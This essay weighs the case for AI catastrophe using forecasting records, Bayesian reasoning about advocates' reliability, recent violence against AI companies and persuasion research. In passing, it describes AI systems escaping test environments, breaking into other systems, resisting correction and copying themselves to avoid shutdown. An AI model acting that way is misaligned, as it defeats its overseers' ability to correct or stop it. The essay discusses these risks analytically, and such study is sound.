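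Part of the superforecasters' mistake probably does matter, since anyone who thought extinction unlikely because they expected slow AI progress should now raise their estimate. When superforecasters in the tournament had to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their probability of extinction, but only to about 1%. The experts' 3% therefore reflected both an expectation of faster progress and a different view of what powerful AI would do once it existed. Benchmark scores provide little evidence about the second.

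A later project brought together 22 people from the two camps. The median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the worried participants 31. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Each side could also summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement.

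In the earlier example, a campaigner's five correct answers to short-term questions raised Ruth's credence in catastrophe from 2% to 31%. That assumed that anyone who is reliable on short-term questions is also reliable about catastrophe. Suppose Ruth thinks there is only a 50% chance that this is true. If it is false, the two skills are unrelated, and the campaigner has a 50% chance of being good at short-term questions. The same five answers then raise her credence only to 4.3%. Even if she had been 90% sure that the skill carries over, she would reach only 14%. Her credence rises less because she finds it easier to believe that the campaigner is good at short-term forecasting and bad at forecasting catastrophe than that a catastrophe is coming.

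### The records of Yudkowsky, Hinton and the sceptics

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued against giving Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom more weight than the opinion of any other intelligent person who has spent a long time on the subject. He gave several examples of overconfidence:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive no later than 2010.
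- In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having some key insights and writing an AI that then improved itself, without much computing power. Today's systems need enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side of the debate better.

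Garfinkel called these examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of 40 predictions a 90% probability will be wrong about four of them, and a critic who prints only those four can make the forecaster look foolish. Failures are more damaging if the forecaster was almost certain, because such forecasts should hardly ever fail. The nanotechnology guess is uncomfortably similar to Yudkowsky's present view, because both predict human extinction from a technology that does not yet exist, but he made it more than 25 years ago.

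By early 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano had each estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8%, about the same as the experts in the forecasting tournament, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. An AI did win gold by then, so Yudkowsky's estimate was closer than Christiano's or that of either group in the tournament.

Hinton made his best-known mistake at a conference in Toronto in 2016, when he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still training radiologists, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

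Hinton was right that neural networks would become good at reading scans, but wrong about what this would do to a profession that also involves talking to doctors, performing procedures and taking legal responsibility. A forecast of extinction also has to infer what will happen in the world from what a system can do. Hinton had made the opposite mistake about AI in general, since until 2023 he thought systems more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away. His record therefore doesn't justify simply adjusting his forecasts up or down.

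Prominent sceptics have mostly been wrong about what AI could do. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In March 2022, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He was right that language models would keep making things up, but his title was a poor forecast of the next four years. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable than its predecessors, and progress has since accelerated.

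These errors leave little support for the argument that AI is safe because language models can't become very capable. They do much less to weaken other arguments for reassurance. LeCun's example of the table, for instance, is no evidence against someone who expects powerful AI to be controllable, since that view doesn't assume language models will stay weak.

### Scoring a record without choosing the cases

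Critics and admirers of any forecaster can find examples that support their view, so it is fairer to set the rules for judging forecasts before looking at the results.

1. Choose a complete body of statements, such as everything the person published in two particular years or all their public bets. One person from each camp should compile the list.
2. Keep every forecast that has a date and an outcome both camps would recognise. Count the vague ones too, because someone whose forecasts are nearly all vague has no record, good or bad.
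3. Decide in advance what words mean as probabilities. "Almost certainly" might count as 95%.
4. Score each forecast by the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score, and lower is better.
5. Compare the average with the scores of other people who answered the same questions at the same time, and with a formula that continues the trend.
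6. Treat closely related forecasts as one, as with the tournament's questions about AI.
7. Keep separate scores for what AI can do, when it will be able to do it, and what will happen as a result.

On the Mathematical Olympiad question, where a lower score is better, Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.71, Christiano's 8% scores 0.85, and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95. Someone who had answered 50% without thinking would have beaten them all with 0.25, so one question proves little about forecasting skill. A person who gives 2.3% to each of 40 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen.

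The comparison in the fifth step also stops people from earning a good record from easy questions. A sceptic who predicts every January that AI will not end the world that year will score almost perfectly, but so will Hubinger if he predicts the same. Only questions they answer differently can help a listener choose between them.

Some forecasters have already committed to predictions that can be checked. In 2022, Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet on five things he thought AI would not be able to do by 2029, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI could do at least three of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate scores for machine learning researchers,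 superforecasters and prediction markets. If Hubinger and Marcus both entered, listeners would know within two years which of them was the better judge of what AI can do, but they still wouldn't know whose judgment to trust on whether it will kill anyone.

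## Whether disreputable advocates weaken an argument

Few people will wait two years to learn whether Hubinger or Marcus forecasts better. It is quicker to judge a claim by who else believes it. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put up a billboard beside a Chicago motorway showing Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. The caption read, "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" Heartland took it down after about a day, when even some of its allies objected.

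The billboard implied that the claim is less likely to be true because murderers believe it. People now reason the same way about AI. One man who feared AI allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house, and another allegedly threatened to murder OpenAI's staff. Prosecutors have also linked several killings to a cult-like group with roots in the same online community as MIRI.

### Frightening claims attract frightening people

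By Bayes' rule, violent believers count against a claim only if they are more likely to appear when it is false than when it is true. Suppose that one in ten million of the people who hear that AI will kill everyone turns violent, whether or not the claim is true. If 30 million people hear it, the chance that at least one turns violent is about 95%, and Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million.

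Suppose false alarms spread slightly further than true ones, so violent believers turn up in 98% of cases where the claim is false and 95% of cases where it is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, and a listener who gave the claim a 2% chance of being true would lower that to 1.94% on learning of violent believers. If true alarms spread further and the two figures are swapped, the listener would raise it to 2.06%.

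To halve the 2%, the listener would have to believe that, if the claim were true, there would be only about a 48% chance of violent people taking it up. That is hard to believe of a real threat to everyone alive, which would need to set off only one unstable person. Good causes have had violent supporters too. John Brown was right about how bad American slavery was, and his men hacked five settlers to death in Kansas in 1856.

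Listeners can check their reaction to a disreputable advocate by imagining the reverse case. If an admirer of AI firebombed the home of someone who campaigns against it, hardly anyone would conclude that an AI catastrophe had become more likely.

### Reversed stupidity

Yudkowsky named this mistake in a 2007 blog post, *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*. Foolish people are not reliably wrong, so nobody can find the truth by reversing their beliefs. He compared them to a car with a broken engine, which won't drive backwards at 200 miles an hour. In a later passage, which Econlib (2011) reprinted, he applied the point to flying saucers. Many "embarrassing people" believe in them, but this is evidence against aliens only if saucer cults would be rarer in a world that aliens visited.

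Disreputable advocates don't make a claim false. The Nazi government ran one of the first big public campaigns against smoking, and smoking does cause lung cancer. Yudkowsky benefits from this principle now that some embarrassing people believe his warnings, but he published it long before they caused him any trouble, and readers can check the reasoning without trusting him.

An Econlib reader raised the good objection that if there are many saucer cultists, a person who reports a sighting is more likely to be one of them, so the reports are worth less. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, develops the same idea with an example. Two respected archaeologists, both Mormons, publish papers. One claims that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound equally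 unlikely, but the second deserves more attention. Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first claim, so a Mormon archaeologist might well make it without good evidence, whereas nobody has an obvious reason to invent the second. If it turned out that many Mormons read their scripture as saying that Zulus came from Australia, the second paper would deserve no more attention than the first.

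The believers in this example weaken the claim only by cancelling support that someone else's testimony had given it. So, according to the reply, they can never push the claim's probability below the prior.

For AI, this matters if the credible speakers got their belief from the disreputable ones. Suppose a specialist's warning raises a listener's credence from 2% to 5.8%. The listener then learns that the specialist adopted the doctrine of a closed group years earlier and would have given the warning whatever the evidence showed. The listener's credence should return to 2%. If there is only an even chance that this is true of the specialist, the credence should fall to 2.6%, as in the earlier example of staff who were convinced before they arrived.

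There is little sign that credible researchers got their concerns about AI from disreputable advocates. Hubinger worked at MIRI, and members of the cult-like group had read MIRI's writings, but sharing a source does not mean they learned from each other. Hinton had heard warnings about AI catastrophe for years without accepting them, and changed his mind after seeing what new systems could do.

A claim also becomes less credible when all its advocates are disreputable. Suppose that at least some well-informed people would endorse the claim in 90% of the cases where it is true and 30% of the cases where it is false. If they have all examined it and none will endorse it, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, and the listener's credence falls from 2% to 0.3%. The whole drop comes from the lack of informed support, not from the cranks' endorsement. This is a good reason to dismiss most claims of perpetual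 motion, but it does not apply to either side of the debate about AI catastrophe, because some prominent researchers take the danger seriously and others think it is exaggerated.

| What the listener learns | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Violent people believe the claim | 2% | 1.9% |
| The specialist who gave a warning may have been repeating a group's doctrine (an even chance) | 5.8% | 2.6% |
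| The specialist was certainly repeating it | 5.8% | 2% |
| No well-informed person will endorse the claim | 2% | 0.3% |

A commenter on the LessWrong reply added another case. If many people badly want evidence for a claim and find very little after years of searching, the evidence probably doesn't exist. Campaigners have looked for signs that AI systems will act against their makers' wishes and have found some, including the escapes from testing environments that the companies disclosed. Those signs are only weak evidence that AI will cause extinction, so this test is mostly inconclusive.

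### The violence, and who was behind it

The cult-like group is usually called the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, whom many describe as its leader. Its members reject the name and deny that they are a group. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reports that the group has links to six deaths and that LaSota would represent herself in a federal gun case.

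The dead were a landlord in California, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, the parents of one member in Pennsylvania, and two of the group's associates. The four outsiders had no known connection with AI companies. The group's beliefs combine anarchism and veganism with a theory that the two halves of the brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. LaSota had been part of the rationalist community, the network of people around Yudkowsky's writings, but had fallen out with its institutions. In 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest against an organisation closely tied to MIRI.

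The case gives a listener some reason to examine the wider community's judgment more closely. People who pride themselves on following an argument wherever it leads may attract newcomers who will act on a bad argument with terrible results. But a few people out of thousands are weak evidence about the rest, and the killings provide almost no evidence about how superintelligence would behave.

The link with AI is more direct in the case of Sam Kirchner, who co-founded the protest group Stop AI in 2024. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place in November 2025, after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. He then disappeared and was still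 missing in April 2026.

Stop AI expelled him. In a public statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, it said that it knew of no specific threat but feared he might be a danger to himself or others, and that it had taken steps to warn security staff at the big AI companies. A group that wanted violence would have been unlikely to do that.

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he also allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, and was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer told reporters in July that Moreno-Gama had acute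 psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment.

The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called Moreno-Gama a member of PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt work on the most advanced AI systems, and said he held six "community roles" there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) disputes this, saying that he joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier, posted 34 messages, and had no role in the organisation. It also says its moderators had warned him about one message they found ambiguous. Both sides may be right about the roles, because a "role" on Discord can be just a label on a user's account. Moreno-Gama also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told it would, and posted nothing more.

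PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence, but they disagree about breaking the law. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman that she had "kicked out" Kirchner and his co-founder because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Stop AI still uses it. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports that Wynd Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence over an AI protest. Going to jail for a protest shows sincerity, and it would be unfair to group her with a man accused of attempted murder.

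Some of the hostility to AI companies has nothing to do with extinction. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, report that police in San Francisco have responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. One man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic employees, but his complaint was about an alleged theft. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that protesters ransacked an AI laboratory in September and called on people, in graffiti, to "burn the data centers". People hate data centres for many reasons, including electricity bills. Attributing all these incidents to people who expect extinction would overstate how violent those people are.

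Tan mainly argues that the attack on Altman was the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised PauseAI and Stop AI, similarly told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame such acts on the groups' mere existence, and warns that ignoring people's concerns can also push some towards violence. Other experts blame the industry's own rhetoric. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that people can become desperate when they hear that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives.

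Tan and Weiss-Blatt may be right about the effects of such talk, which would give Yudkowsky a reason to choose his words more carefully. It would not make him wrong about AI, because a true warning can also drive someone to violence. Even if PauseAI is innocent of the attack, its statement may exaggerate how many experts agree with it. The statement describes concern about advanced AI as the consensus among the field's foremost experts, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's views.

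### When an argument against the person is sound

An ad hominem argument uses facts about a person as evidence against their claim. Logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, but the psychologists Ulrike Hahn, Mike Oaksford and Adam Harris think this is too strict. On their Bayesian account, the strength of testimony depends on how reliable the speaker is, so facts about the speaker's reliability should affect how far listeners believe it.

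In the earlier model of a source that may be guessing, a warning from an unknown speaker raised the listener's credence from 2% to 5.8%. Suppose the listener then learns something about the speaker that should have cut the starting trust from 50% to 10%. The credence falls to 2.4%. If the discovery destroys all trust, it falls to 2%, where it began, and no further scandal can reduce it. (The exception is a speaker who is systematically wrong, which requires the speaker to know the truth.)

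An ad hominem argument is sound when the listener is relying on the speaker's word, the fact cited against the speaker makes them more likely to say the same thing even if it is false, and the conclusion is only that the testimony deserves less weight. The attacks on Coxon's motives meet these conditions to varying degrees. A conviction for fraud, unlike one for assault, would be a good reason to doubt someone's account of a private conversation. Acute psychosis impairs a person's ability to tell what is real, so it would undermine nearly anything Moreno-Gama said about AI at the time. But he had no inside knowledge, so his opinion should not have persuaded anyone regardless.

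In 2009, Hahn and Harris tested part of this account with Adam Corner in two experiments that varied both the strength of an argument and the reliability of its source. The two factors combined roughly by multiplication, as Bayes' rule predicts. An unreliable source reduced the force of a strong argument more than that of a weak one, which had little force to begin with.

In 2012, Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Koed Madsen then tested an extreme case, the argument that something must be bad because Hitler did it. By Bayes' rule, the argument's force depends on how much more likely Hitler was to do a thing if it was bad than if it was good. In two experiments, the researchers asked participants to estimate such probabilities, used the estimates to calculate how convincing each person should find the argument, and compared this with how convincing the person did find it. In a third, the researchers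 supplied the frequencies. The predictions matched people's judgments well in all three experiments.

These results suggest that people who use ad hominem arguments often reason consistently from their beliefs, but they don't show that those beliefs are correct. Someone who thinks that only cranks worry about AI will naturally treat a crank's worry as a reason to dismiss the concern. The reasoning may be valid, but the assumption is false, because Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI and is not a crank.

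### Arguments from where the belief came from

A claim can also resemble older, disreputable ones. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot compares warnings about AI with much older stories about the end of the world. Thelot concludes from the similarities that the warnings matter less for policy and are "more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". The technology critic Paris Marx has called such scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI companies' products sound more powerful than they are.

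The best-known argument of this kind comes from a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will transform the human condition, and longtermism holds that shaping the far future is one of the most important things people can do. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the paper examines why so many people are trying to build artificial general intelligence and traces much of the motivation to eugenics. One link is Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society.

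Gebru and Torres mainly attack the project of building AGI. They also argue that its supporters use talk of safety to avoid answering for the harm their systems already do. Readers who conclude that AI catastrophe is unlikely because the people who fear it have eugenicist forebears are making their own inference.

That inference fails for the same reason as Heartland's billboard. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which the formula for counting overlapping opinions relies on. His views on eugenics don't make the formula less valid. Resemblance to an old myth is also a poor test of whether a claim is true. A nuclear explosion resembles the fire from heaven in the Book of Revelation, but that was no reason to doubt the reports from Hiroshima.

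A history like this can still weaken someone's testimony. People who grow up on stories of murderous robots, or join a movement that expects superintelligence to arrive, are more likely to predict catastrophe whatever the evidence shows, so their predictions are weaker evidence. Gebru and Torres's argument is even stronger when applied to advice. A longtermist who counts trillions of possible future people may favour drastic measures against a 1% risk of extinction. A listener who does not share those values need not accept the recommendation, even if the 1% estimate is right.

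The history does not weaken evidence that people gathered independently of the tradition. If a company's records show that its model broke into another company's systems, it makes no difference whether the engineer who found them has read Bostrom. The fear is also older than most of the bundle. In a lecture in 1951, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but he also argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. A listener who dismisses the novel still has to decide whether those reasons are good.

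In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all. It is a poor guide to what people think about catastrophe, because it covers both Yudkowsky, a rationalist who expects AI to kill everyone, and Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* and wants people to fear AGI less. If their shared intellectual ancestry discredits Yudkowsky's fear, it should also discredit Goertzel's confidence. Thelot's comparison also applies to both sides, since the old stories of the end of the world usually promised paradise to the saved, and the people who now promise a world without disease or work have inherited that promise.

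### How audiences react

An advocate can lose an audience without the evidence changing. Experiments on persuasion measure what people believe rather than what they should believe, so they are useful to campaigners choosing a spokesperson. For listeners, they are mainly useful as a warning about their own reactions.

In 2018, the psychologist Ralph Barnes and colleagues asked 439 college students and 199 other adults to read a series of scientific claims, each followed by an attack on the evidence or on the scientist who made the claim. An accusation of misconduct reduced belief in the claim about as much as criticism of the evidence did, and an alleged conflict of interest reduced it about as much as an allegation of fraud. Less relevant attacks, such as saying that the scientist went to an undistinguished university, had little effect.

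The participants were right to ignore the university but probably too hard on conflicts of interest. A scientist with a financial interest may still have done the work honestly, whereas invented data gives the listener no evidence. A listener who treats "Amodei owns shares" as equivalent to "Amodei made it up" may therefore ignore sound evidence.

Poor arguments can also backfire. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman showed this in 2011 in five experiments on what they called the weak evidence effect. In the first, some participants read a weak but genuine reason to expect a public policy to succeed. They thought success less likely than participants who had read no reason, even though other people judged the reason to be supportive. In another experiment, weak evidence in favour of an outcome made people less willing to bet on it in the 2010 American congressional elections. The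 researchers suggest that people focus on the weak reason they are given and overlook all the others.

Someone who first learns of the subject from a placard reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL" may come away more sceptical, which is a mistake if the placard is merely uninformative. But a bad argument should sometimes lower belief. Harris, Corner and Hahn studied faint praise in 2013, using the example of a reference that says only that a student is polite and punctual. If the referee knows the student well, the reader can infer that there was nothing better to say. In their experiment, faint praise lowered people's opinion when it came from a well-informed source. So if a well-informed source such as Hubinger were asked for his best reason to expect extinction and could offer only the plot of a film, that would be evidence against the claim, whereas the same answer from a stranger would not.

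Research on "radical flanks", the extreme wings of social movements, suggests that violence by some advocates does not turn the public against everyone who shares their cause. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, using the animal rights and climate movements. Participants read about a moderate group in a movement that also contained either a radical group or another moderate one. They supported the moderate group more when the other group was radical, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property or using violence, and not from radical aims.

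The radicals themselves usually lose support. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020, across six experiments, that people support a movement less when it uses extreme forms of protest. A study outside the laboratory is also consistent with radicals helping milder groups. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group.

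PauseAI may not benefit in the same way. The researchers told participants clearly which group had done what, whereas many people will struggle to remember whether Kirchner co-founded PauseAI or Stop AI, though Elmore told Goldman she expects the public to get better at telling such groups apart. The researchers also measured support for organisations, so their results do not show whether violence makes people more or less likely to believe what the organisations say. A person could easily warm to PauseAI after the attack on Altman and still think its fears were nonsense.

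Calm, respectable people also have trouble being believed. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) recalls asking at one of Marx's book events why campaigners against extinction have so little to do with campaigners against data centres, and the audience laughing. Wennerberg does not judge whether the predictions are true, and accepts that safety researchers mean what they say, but finds their composure baffling. Most people who thought there was a serious chance of extinction next year would be terrified, yet Hubinger reported his figure of more than 10% as if it were "a fun little factoid". Stop AI's protesters seem "a little bit mad", though nobody doubts that they believe what they say.

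Some listeners will dismiss Hubinger for being too calm and the protesters for being too upset. But if calm makes a warning less credible, distress should make it more credible. Anyone who discounts the claim in both cases had made up their mind before hearing either speaker.

One way to avoid this is to read the argument before learning who made it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, did so by accident. In a 2000 essay for *Wired*, he described reading a passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage argued that people might come to depend on machines so completely that they could no longer turn them off. Joy learned only on the next page that it was written by Kaczynski, who had gravely injured a friend of his with a bomb. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in the reasoning. He began showing friends the passage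 in the book and watching their reactions when they found out who had written it.

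## Whether the source still matters once the argument can be checked

Joy's friends could judge Kaczynski's passage without knowing who wrote it, because all the reasoning was on the page and they did not have to take his word for anything. Someone who can check an argument this thoroughly seems not to need to know anything about its author, whether the author is a murderer or a Nobel laureate.

Yudkowsky used probability theory to argue in 2007 that a good enough argument screens off the authority of the person who gives it. One fact screens off another when knowing the first makes the second uninformative. His example was a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and usually makes the path slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the path is slippery is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes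 nothing, because night affects the path only through the sprinkler.

Expert opinion is like the night in this example. When a claim is true there is usually good evidence for it, and the evidence persuades experts, so their opinion is a sign that the evidence exists. Someone who has seen and fully understood the evidence learns nothing more from the opinion:

P(claim is true, given the argument and the expert's opinion) = P(claim is true, given the argument)

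The reverse does not hold, because someone who knows only the expert's opinion can still learn a great deal from the reasons for it.

The source matters least in mathematics. If a computer can check a proof line by line, the author's reputation is irrelevant. Yudkowsky greatly admired the physicist E. T. Jaynes, but he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and the algebra was enough to prove it. Yudkowsky accepted that outside mathematics, authority always carries some weight. An expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and may judge a step in the argument using intuitions that took 30 years to develop.

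### Which steps an outsider can check

The case for AI catastrophe is much more like an expert's judgment than a proof. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual reasoning about AI with the wrong goals in five steps. The table shows what an outsider can check at each step and what they have to take on trust or judge for themselves.

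| Step | What an outsider can check | What needs trust or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do | Published cases of systems that followed an instruction but defeated its purpose | Whether better training will solve the problem |
| Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running and gain resources | The logic, since a system that is off achieves nothing | Whether real systems will act on such reasons |
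| AI that improves itself may soon far surpass people | Public test results | What companies report about AI speeding up their own research |
| Such an AI would resist correction | Experiments on released models | Experiments on unreleased models, and whether the results apply to stronger ones |
| A superintelligence would defeat any attempt to regain control | Very little | Nearly all of it |

The last step almost follows from the definition of a superintelligence, since anything that far surpassed people at planning and persuasion would be hard to outwit. That can make it look like the most secure step, but the definition does not show that anyone can build a superintelligence, or when.

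Swoboda and colleagues use these steps as background. They mainly discuss three popular arguments on the other side, which also mix claims a reader can look up with ones that require judgment.

The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. This is a claim about public affairs, so outsiders can check it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, and that public interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. They conclude that the evidence for distraction is weak. Even strong evidence of distraction would not show that catastrophe is unlikely, because a true warning can also distract people.

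According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only when combined with human carelessness, ignorance or malice, so we should work on those and not spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every possible failure counts as human frailty, the premise is trivially true and doesn't help us decide what to study. A reader can assess this reply without knowing anything about AI.

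The Checkpoints Argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Swoboda and colleagues reply that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. They also predict that a superintelligence would copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. Readers can look up whether any leading company joined the pause, but they can only judge how plausible the prediction is.

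One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute. This has no bearing on which bills the governor signed, but it is more relevant to the choice of arguments, because the team picked the three it considered most popular in the media, and the most popular arguments against a view may not be the best ones. The team acknowledges that there are others.

### Why the source keeps some weight

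Readers can miss mistakes. Suppose 80% of a careful author's arguments are sound, compared with 20% of a careless author's. A reader studies one argument from each and finds nothing wrong with either. How much the reader should trust each argument depends on how well they catch fatal flaws.

| Share of fatal flaws the reader catches | Chance the careful author's argument is sound | Chance the careless author's argument is sound |
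|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
| 60% | 91% | 38% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The author's reputation becomes irrelevant only when the reader can check every step of the argument, as a computer does with a proof. Most people reading about superintelligence can check far less than that.

A speaker can also mislead people by choosing which true results to report. Suppose a safety test gives an alarming result half the time if a catastrophe is coming and a quarter of the time if it isn't. If a campaigner runs three separate tests and all three are alarming, the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, and a listener who gave catastrophe a 2% chance should raise that to 14%. But if the campaigner ran 20 tests and published only three alarming ones, the results are weak evidence. Twenty tests would produce at least three alarming results about 91% of the time even with no catastrophe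 coming, and almost 100% of the time with one coming. The ratio is therefore only 1.1, and the listener should end at 2.2%.

Checking the three published results would not reveal the problem, because all three are genuine. The listener needs to know how many tests the campaigner ran, and usually has only the campaigner's word for it. A company that publishes three reassuring results out of 20 misleads people in the same way.

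Finally, some people argue well enough to make false claims convincing. Scott Alexander describes experiencing this in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised version of ancient history and found it obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, each of whom seemed to have proved a different theory of Noah's Flood. Since the theories contradicted one another, most of the proofs had to be wrong. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

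If false arguments on a subject sound as convincing to you as true ones, the likelihood ratio for a convincing argument is 1, and by Bayes' rule you should stay at your prior. Alexander thinks most people are right to react this way to arguments for strange conclusions, because otherwise any swindler could talk them into anything. But he also thinks that people who take strange arguments seriously, though more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, are the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

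His solution works less well for AI than for ancient history, because there is no expert consensus to defer to. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and LeCun differ so much that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. A listener who gives up on the arguments must also ignore clever ones that AI is safe, and is left with a prior. The priors for extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

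### How people combine an argument with its source

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, tested how people weigh an argument's content together with its source. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short conversations. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. Depending on the version, there was one experiment or fifty, and Dave had read about it in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10. More experiments and a better source both raised the ratings, and the number of experiments made more difference when the source was *Science*.

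That is sensible, because Jimmy has not seen any of the experiments, and whoever wrote the email could have invented all fifty. Hahn and colleagues show that a partly reliable source can move belief only so far, however strong the evidence it describes. In the earlier model, a warning from a speaker whom the listener trusts at 50%, and who had an even chance of giving it anyway, can never have a ratio above 3. For belief to move further, the listener needs another source or has to see the evidence directly.

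In the second experiment, 120 students at Cardiff University said whether they thought an energy drink would give them more energy, before and after reading a message about it. The message came from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email, and it cited either figures and scientific tests, praise from athletes, or little more than the drink's bubbles and name. The source made a statistically significant difference only when the message cited praise from athletes.

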